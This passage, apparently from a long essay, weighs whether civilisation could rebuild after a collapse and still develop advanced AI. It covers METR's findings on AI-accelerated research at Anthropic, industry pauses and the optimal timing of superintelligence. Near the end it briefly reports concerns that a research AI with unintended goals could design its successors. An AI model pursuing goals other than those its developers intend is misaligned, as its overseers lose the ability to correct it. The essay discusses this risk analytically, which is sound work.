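
- about 2,000 years from hunting and gathering to established farming;
- about 2,500 years from early farming to a complex pre-industrial society;
- about 500 years from there to a modern industrial one.

Going through all the stages again would take an estimated total of about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. The figures describe typical development under good conditions, and Jehn is unsure whether a second civilisation would complete the last stage. If the survivors kept farming, cities and writing, only that last stage would remain, and the estimate would fall to about 500 years.

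The last stage can go much faster than that. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years by using technology that other countries had already developed. Jehn thinks survivors wouldn't have this help, because no industrial country would be left to provide it. But they might still have books and machines from before the collapse, so 500 years could be too long. One reader of Rodriguez's draft guessed that after most collapses, people would have twentieth-century technology within ten years.

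### What the survivors would inherit

Optimists have good reasons to expect a faster second attempt. Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* is a guide to rebuilding civilisation, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people have used metal without destroying it. Even a badly rusted skyscraper would be rich ore to a blacksmith a thousand years from now.

Old machines could also leave survivors with much less to reinvent. Rodriguez cites the precision screw, which first took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement to develop. Anyone who found one in the ruins could use it to cut more. In the 1980s a machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap.

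Books can also survive for centuries in a dry climate. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and Rodriguez counts about 80,000 in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Their books would last long enough if people started reading and copying them soon after the collapse, but not if people waited thousands of years, as in her slower estimates.

Dartnell thinks the most valuable thing to pass on is an idea that people can test for themselves. He argues that the ancient Romans could have made a microscope and discovered germs if somebody had told them how, since he was able to make glass himself over a weekend from sand, seashells and soda ash. But he doubts that ordinary libraries would be enough, because they explain how engineers do things now, and survivors would need to know the hundred steps leading up to that.

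### The missing coal

The most common objection is that survivors would lack fuel. *Collections* (2022), a history blog's essay on why Rome never industrialised, describes the Industrial Revolution as a move from an organic economy to a mineral one, which supplied far more energy than plants and animals could. Britain's annual iron production rose from about 2,500 tonnes in the early 1700s to 2.5 million by 1850, a scale that Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal* describes as impossible without coal. *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* compared cities at different distances from coal-bearing rock and found that coal strongly affected their size from 1800 onwards.

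People have already burned much of the fuel that was easiest to reach. *Irrecoverable collapse*, a forum post, calls this fuel a one-time endowment and argues that a fallen civilisation couldn't industrialise again by the same route. In his 2015 essay *Out of the Ashes*, Dartnell asks whether anyone would build wasteful early steam engines without cheap coal, or could build a petrol engine without practising on steam first.

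However, Dartnell's essay was a thought experiment about a world without accessible coal, and he doesn't think today's world is like that. He told 80,000 Hours that survivors would struggle to find oil, but plenty of coal remains close to the surface, including in China and Russia. Rodriguez points out that in 2018 a single surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons, twice as much as all of Britain in 1850. Much less coal could remain a century or two from now, which is one reason MacAskill wants people to stop burning it.

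Survivors could also use charcoal, as much of Brazil's steel industry does. If most people had died, forests would grow back over the empty farmland within a decade or two. Charcoal would become scarcer as the population recovered and wanted the land for food again. England ran into this problem in Elizabethan times and turned to coal. Water and wind could supply electricity, but Dartnell sees no easy way to get enough concentrated heat from sunlight to smelt metal or make cement.

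A shortage of fuel is therefore less likely to prevent one recovery soon after a collapse than several recoveries in a row. Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources to rebuild once or even a few times, but is much less sure there are enough to rebuild many times.

### Was industry a lucky accident?

People invented farming many times but industry only once. The philosopher Karim Jebari argues from this contrast that a second industrial revolution would be unlikely. *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse*, a post about his talk, replies that industry spread around the world within decades, before other societies could invent it themselves. *Collections* similarly notes how connected the world already was in the 1700s.

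The reply removes the evidence for luck, but it doesn't show that industry was bound to appear. Some historians think Song China came close to industrialising in the eleventh century, when it had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machines. They disagree about whether the Song had bad luck or lacked something essential that Britain had. Some of Britain's suggested advantages, such as its combination of high wages and cheap energy, might not recur for a long time.

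Luck would matter less the second time if people remembered that industry was possible. Eighteenth-century inventors didn't know where steam power would lead, but survivors surrounded by rusting turbines would have a good idea. Luck would matter much more if people had forgotten what the turbines were for.

### How Rome's concrete disappeared

Rome is a useful test of how much ruins and books help people rebuild. Its western empire fell in the fifth century. The city of Rome had perhaps a million people at its height, and no European city was that large again until London around 1800. Rodriguez writes that people mostly couldn't make concrete structures again until 1824, about 1,350 years after the fall, even though they could still study the Pantheon.

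She thinks modern survivors would do better because they would have books. But the Romans had books too, though far fewer copies of each. The architect Vitruvius wrote down how to mix lime with volcanic ash to make concrete that sets under water, and medieval scribes kept copying his treatise. So builders had both an example and a recipe, but they may have lacked the right materials, the practical skill or a ruler who wanted another Pantheon. A speaker quoted in Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* likewise said that aqueducts are worthless without a society to maintain them.

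Samo Burja, who writes on why institutions decay, argues that much of a civilisation's knowledge is tacit, meaning that it isn't written down and people learn it by working with those who already have it. Small groups lose such knowledge easily, because most pupils turn out a little worse than their teacher and a small group seldom produces one who is better. The people of the Torres Islands in the Pacific, for example, forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and couldn't leave.

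Europe's long recovery is a poor guide to how long a global one would take. The eastern half of the Roman Empire lasted another thousand years, and within about 600 years of Rome's fall, China had surpassed Rome's technology. Help from these societies sped up Europe's recovery, and no such help would be available after a global collapse. But survivors of a modern collapse might be trying to rebuild an industrial economy they knew had existed, which medieval Europeans were not.

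### What would be left of AI

AI survives as papers that explain how to build it, as chips, and as model weights, which are the numbers a system learns in training. The leading American companies keep their best weights private, but several Chinese laboratories publish theirs, so copies exist on computers all over the world.

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, take up about 500 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Running the model takes much more equipment. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has enough memory and draws about 10 kilowatts, or nearly 90,000 kilowatt-hours a year running continuously. Rodriguez mentions a traditional windmill that researchers fitted with a generator, which produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. If survivors could store the power or put up with interruptions, one such windmill could run the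 server a little over half the time. Smaller models can run on an ordinary laptop.

For a few decades, then, a group with an undamaged server and a mechanic could have a very capable AI. It could help with the problem Dartnell raises about libraries, because people could ask it for the next step from whatever level they had reached. They would have to test its answers, since it would sometimes be wrong and there might be no expert to correct it.

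The equipment wouldn't last through a slow recovery. Hard drives in regular use often fail within ten years, flash memory can lose data if it goes several years without power, and archival tape typically has a rated life of about thirty years. Chips have no moving parts and may last longer, but they need working power supplies, cooling and circuit boards. To keep model weights for centuries, survivors would have to make new drives and copy the weights onto them.

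Paper lasts longer, but it is far better for recording ideas than for storing model weights. After the first atomic bomb test, the president of Harvard asked his librarian to plan a microfilm record of civilisation, according to a passage from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* that Rodriguez quotes. The librarian's plan covered 500,000 books, or 250 million pages. At 4,000 characters a page, printing the weights of that trillion-parameter model would take about as many pages. The paper that introduced the transformer is about fifteen pages long. After a collapse lasting centuries, people might well find a description of how AI works, but they would almost certainly not find a working AI.

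### The second attempt

The first time, researchers had to find out whether machines could learn to reason at all, and they spent decades on approaches that led nowhere. People who found the right fifteen pages of research could skip most of that. But neural networks weren't practical the first time until chips improved, so having the ideas early wouldn't save much time if the chips took as long to develop again.

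Chips may be the hardest thing to rebuild. Dartnell doubts that survivors could jump straight to solar panels, because only an already advanced industry can make the extremely pure silicon the panels need. He says microchips use essentially the same technology. A salvaged chip is also less useful than a salvaged screw, because survivors couldn't use it to make another.

The second civilisation would also have to pay for chip factories. Ours could fund them by selling processors to phone makers and gamers long before AI brought in much money. A smaller population would have less to spend. But the second civilisation would know from the start that the investment could pay off, and might build chips for AI decades earlier in its history than we did.

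A recovering civilisation might also choose not to build advanced AI. Rodriguez thinks hostility to technology would hardly slow recovery, because every group of survivors would have to stay hostile for a very long time, and she can't think of a useful technology that the whole world has given up without a substitute. But her argument is about rejecting technology in general. If AI had caused the collapse, people who remembered this might ban only AI.

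### How many attempts?

A simple formula shows what the answer depends on. Let r be the chance that people rebuild industry after any given collapse, and s the chance that a rebuilt civilisation develops AI before it collapses in turn. If X is the chance that somebody eventually succeeds after a first collapse, then X = r × (s + (1 − s) × X), which gives

X = rs / (1 − r(1 − s)).

To estimate s, suppose a rebuilt industrial society needs 250 years to reach today's technology, as the first one did, and then has to finish the remaining research. With the illustrative collapse risk of 0.5% a year, s is 28% if five years of research remain and 14% if 150 years remain.

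| Chance of rebuilding after each collapse | AI eventually, 5 years of research left | AI eventually, 150 years left |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22% | 12% |
| 90% | 72% | 55% |
| 99% | 97% | 93% |

Whether a collapsed civilisation eventually develops advanced AI depends far more on its chance of rebuilding than on how much research is left. If people can nearly always rebuild, as Bostrom expects, a collapse only delays advanced AI, though by centuries or millennia. If they have only a 50% chance of rebuilding, a collapse probably prevents it.

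The table assumes that rebuilding is equally likely every time. If there were only enough fuel and scrap for one recovery, then even if that recovery were 90% likely, the chance of reaching advanced AI would be 25% with five years of research left to do and 12% with 150. If surviving knowledge cut the time needed to catch up from 250 years to 100, the 25% would rise to 53%.

These chances all apply only after a collapse. Someone who expects AI within five years can mostly ignore them, because a collapse is unlikely to come first, but whether people could try again is one of the most important things to know for someone who expects to wait 150 years.

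## Whether AI could sustain research without a thriving human economy

A declining society might never need a second attempt, because machines could take over work that it no longer had enough people to do. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson writes that the economy can keep growing if people make human-level AI cheap enough before the decline goes too far. In his account, machines replace the missing workers once that goal is met. The main challenge to the necessity claim is that AI well short of human level already does some of the work of AI research, so it may also help a shrinking society reach the goal.

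### Automated research and automated industry

The strength of the challenge depends on which work AI takes over. In automated research, AI does most of the thinking, programming and planning, while people keep running the chip factories, power stations and mines. In automated industry, machines run those too, and build and repair one another.

Today's software has not reached the stage of automated research or automated industry. Tivy's point that software would not survive the collapse of our culture would still hold under automated research, because people would still have plenty to do. Under automated industry, he expects people to have only non-productive roles.

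| | Automated research | Automated industry |
|---|---|---|
| What people still do | Build, run and repair factories, power stations and data centres; carry out physical experiments; pay for the work | Own property, pay taxes, take legal responsibility and fill jobs that custom reserves for people |
| If society shrinks slowly | Research can continue with far fewer researchers | Research can continue without people |
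| If society collapses | Research stops as the chips wear out | Research might continue |

Automated industry would end AI's dependence on human society, but it would probably come too late to help anyone build advanced AI. Machines that ran mines, factories and shipping without human help would have to plan, diagnose faults and design replacements, so they would probably already be advanced AI. Perhaps thousands of narrow systems, none very capable alone, could together keep the supply chain running. But Tivy thinks a lack of intelligence is the main thing holding back factory robots now.

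Automated research could come earlier, so it matters more to the necessity claim. It wouldn't refute the claim, because it would still need a working research base, but a society with a falling population and few young scientists might be able to maintain that base for long enough.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on how close automated research is. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen people.

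Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Lifland and colleagues therefore estimate that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly 80% of a doubling on a log scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

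METR's estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included every developer's models, it got 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's further caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster.

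Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up.

Others had explained the acceleration differently. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of it on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubted that AI had made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to explain it. METR agrees that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. But METR also saw internal data from later in 2026 and thinks AI had become the main cause by October.

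People at Anthropic mostly use AI as an assistant, and the company hasn't yet automated research. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

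Automated AI research may not be far off. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

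Figures for individual productivity are more dramatic but harder to trust. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says the increase almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

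Controlled trials have found much smaller effects. In early 2025, open-source programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI. METR (2026) found that some of the same programmers took 18% less time with AI and that new recruits took 4% less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. The true gain could be much larger, because the later trial missed some of the programmers and tasks that benefit most.

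### Making up for missing researchers

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a model of innovation much like Jones's, but count the work of AI as extra researchers. In Jones's notation, this gives

Growth rate of A = α × (H + M)^λ / A^β

where A is the stock of ideas, H is human research effort and M is the effort of AI, measured by how many people could do the same work.

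Anthropic's speed-up gives a rough idea of how much population decline AI could already offset. If AI makes research 1.7 times as fast, a laboratory could keep its old pace with 59% of its staff if researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), or with 49% if they duplicate some of it (λ = 3/4). A population that halves every 60 years falls to 59% of its size in 46 years and to 49% in about 61 years. So if every field gained as much from AI as Anthropic apparently has, present AI could make up for about half a century of decline. Most fields probably gain much less, and few can spend as much on compute.

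Steady progress requires growing research effort, because ideas get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. If total effort has to keep growing at roughly that rate, a falling population can't sustain that growth for long without AI.

Suppose AI does 1% of the world's research today, human effort falls by 1% a year, and the work AI does grows by only 10% a year. Total research effort would dip by about 12% over the first 22 years, return to its starting level after about 36 years, and then grow quickly. AI would do half of all research after 44 years.

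MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI's contribution is growing far faster than that, at 25-fold a year or more. They estimate that the compute developers have for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that the work done with each unit of compute grows about tenfold. At that rate, AI would go from doing 1% of research to doing half in about 17 months.

They use these growth rates to argue that AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. They calculate that this would take at least a 600-fold increase in research effort over the decade. A rough check gives a similar figure, since a century of 4% growth multiplies effort about fiftyfold, and making the same discoveries ten times as fast takes about another factor of ten.

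A declining society needs AI only to replace the researchers it is losing and add a few per cent a year. Someone who finds a technological explosion far-fetched can therefore still expect AI to compensate for falling births.

A society whose chip factories were closing would have to rely more on improving its software. Better AI could write better AI software for the remaining chips, but this process would accelerate only if each doubling of research effort at least doubled the software's performance. Otherwise, each round of improvement would be smaller than the last. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a feedback loop has a roughly even chance of speeding up progress.

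### The tasks left over

These calculations treat AI as a perfect substitute for a researcher. Suppose instead that AI can do 90% of research tasks, instantly and for free, but people have to do the remaining 10%. If all the researchers moved to those tasks, research would go ten times as fast, and no improvement in AI's work on the other 90% could make it faster. In general, if AI can do a share s of the work, the largest possible speed-up is 1/(1 − s).

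The same formula shows how far the number of researchers could fall before research slowed to its present pace. The last column is based on the assumption that the number of researchers halves every 60 years.

| Share of research AI can do | Largest possible speed-up | Decline it could offset |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 60 years |
| 80% | 5 times | 139 years |
| 90% | 10 times | 199 years |
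| 99% | 100 times | 399 years |

These are upper limits, because some delays aren't caused by a shortage of people. Brinsa notes that an experiment set up in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and that ten quick experiments may produce nothing worth keeping.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that extra AI work becomes less useful if laboratories and equipment don't grow along with it. But they argue that AI could still make great progress in mathematics, computer science and other fields that need few physical experiments. In fields that need more, it could reuse old data, run simulations and put an enormous amount of thought into choosing the best experiments. To allow for physical obstacles, they assume that a century of progress would need another tenfold increase in research effort.

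That factor of ten looks like a guess. Extra thinking can replace some experiments, but it can't make patients in a drug trial respond sooner. METR's evidence is more encouraging for AI research, where most experiments run on computers. It saw no major limit on algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next twelve months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

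Twelve months is also very short compared with a population decline. Over decades, AI research needs new chips, so a shortage of factory technicians could hold it back even if it needed no human programmers. If AI did ordinary paid work, such as writing contracts or answering customers, the economy could keep growing while the population fell, and chip factories might keep their large market.

### Machines that run the factories

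AI would need skilful, cheap robots to do without human technicians. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. They expect better AI to solve the problem of controlling the robots, and mass production to lower their cost.

Their example is solar power, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while total installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. On average, the price fell by about 27% each time capacity doubled. If robots followed the same pattern, makers would have to increase total production about 150-fold to cut the price to a tenth.

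The first few doublings would depend on people. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a gradual start, with AI designing robots and managing the human workers who build them. Tivy also expects people to help enthusiastically for the profits, even if the first generation of AGI can't do every job. People and machines would then design better machines, until the machines could replace human labour throughout industry.

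A moderate decline might even speed this up, if companies respond to a shortage of young workers by automating, as Acemoglu and his colleagues found they had in the past. But a collapse would stop the process if it came before robots could make and repair all their own parts, because a robot industry that still needed people for 1% of its work would not last long without them.

### Would a slowdown miss the window?

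Hanson's forecast has a practical side. If innovation is going to run low, deliberately slowing AI could make the world miss its chance.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the AI industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump disagreed (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

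The pauses so far have been very short compared with Hanson's window. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The two pauses, both at one company, total about 25 days, or less than 0.3% of the time between now and a population peak in 2054.

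A longer pause would matter if it delayed AI past the deadline. We can estimate the chance of that from the LEAP experts' forecasts, which imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. If the deadline were the 2054 peak, each year of delay would lower the chance of meeting it by about 1.3 percentage points. Innovation would continue after the peak, however, and with Hanson's equivalent date of 2097, each year of delay would lower the chance by about 0.6 points. A five-year pause would therefore reduce it by between 3 and 7 points, and OpenAI's 25-day pause would reduce it by less than a tenth of a point even if the whole industry had joined in.

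People who expect AI very soon have the least reason to worry about the deadline. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the world could pause for ten years and still have plenty of time. At the slow pace Hanson estimated in 2012, AI would arrive long after the deadline with or without a pause. His warning therefore matters most to someone who expects AI in the second half of this century. Hanson could fairly answer that nobody knows the pace for certain, so it makes sense to save whatever time we can.

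His better argument is that a pause may not end on schedule, and the long stagnation of nuclear power gives this some support. A thirty-year ban on AI would take up all the time before a peak in 2054. The society that had to lift the ban would then have a shrinking economy and fewer researchers to restart the work.

Some advocates do want a very long halt. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although they seem to want people to build superintelligence eventually. A treaty could instead have a fixed end date, or let research resume once developers met certain safety conditions. Hanson's argument is a good reason to insist on such terms, but a much weaker reason to oppose a pause of a few months or years.

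### The cost of waiting

Bostrom also opposes long delays, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases. He compares building it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will certainly die without the operation. His argument does not depend on population decline.

He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy unless the chance that it killed everyone was above about 97%. If it added only 20 years of life, that threshold would be 33%. If safety research gradually lowers the risk, the best delay is usually less than ten years, though it can be much longer if the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

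These results are based only on the interests of people alive today. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, he said that he had left out the perspective of someone who mainly wants to minimise existential risk, and that a final judgement would have to include other important factors.

The omission makes a large difference, because lasting disasters threaten civilisation much more slowly than old age and disease threaten a person. Let P(t) be the chance of an AI catastrophe if people launch superintelligence after t years, and let h be the annual chance of losing the opportunity. The chance of a successful launch is then

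e^(−ht) × (1 − P(t)).

Waiting remains worthwhile as long as safety research raises 1 − P(t) by a larger percentage each year than h takes away. Bostrom credits this kind of rule to a 2021 model by Binder.

Suppose the initial risk of catastrophe is 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a 2.5% annual chance of death. The other two rates in the table are the hazard rates given earlier for lasting interruptions.

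| What would end the opportunity | Annual rate | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| The death of a person alive today | 2.5% | About 5 months |
| A lasting interruption (illustration) | 0.5% | About 14 years |
| A lasting interruption (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, disasters to 2100) | 0.23% | About 21 years |

The figures of 14 and 21 years are based on the assumptions that safety research keeps improving at the same rate, which is far from certain, and that never building superintelligence is as bad as an AI catastrophe. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than never building superintelligence should favour a longer wait. A 21-year wait would end before the 2050s, so a population peak in 2054 is no reason to shorten it.

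Rushing to build advanced AI before the decline could also cause a disaster that ends research. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher pursue the goals they intend. They also think that if a company trained one soon, China could probably steal the methods for building it. Governments would have little time to deal with such problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if history had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

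Neither side can reasonably demand zero risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a forum post, concludes that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It adds that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept more risk. If so, companies and their leaders may deploy AGI well before doing so is in humanity's interest.

Under many of his assumptions, Bostrom favours developing AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. Population decline would not be a reason to avoid that pause, because the hardest research would already be finished. Lifland and colleagues would object that the danger begins earlier, when a company first uses a research AI with the wrong goals to design the AIs that succeed it.
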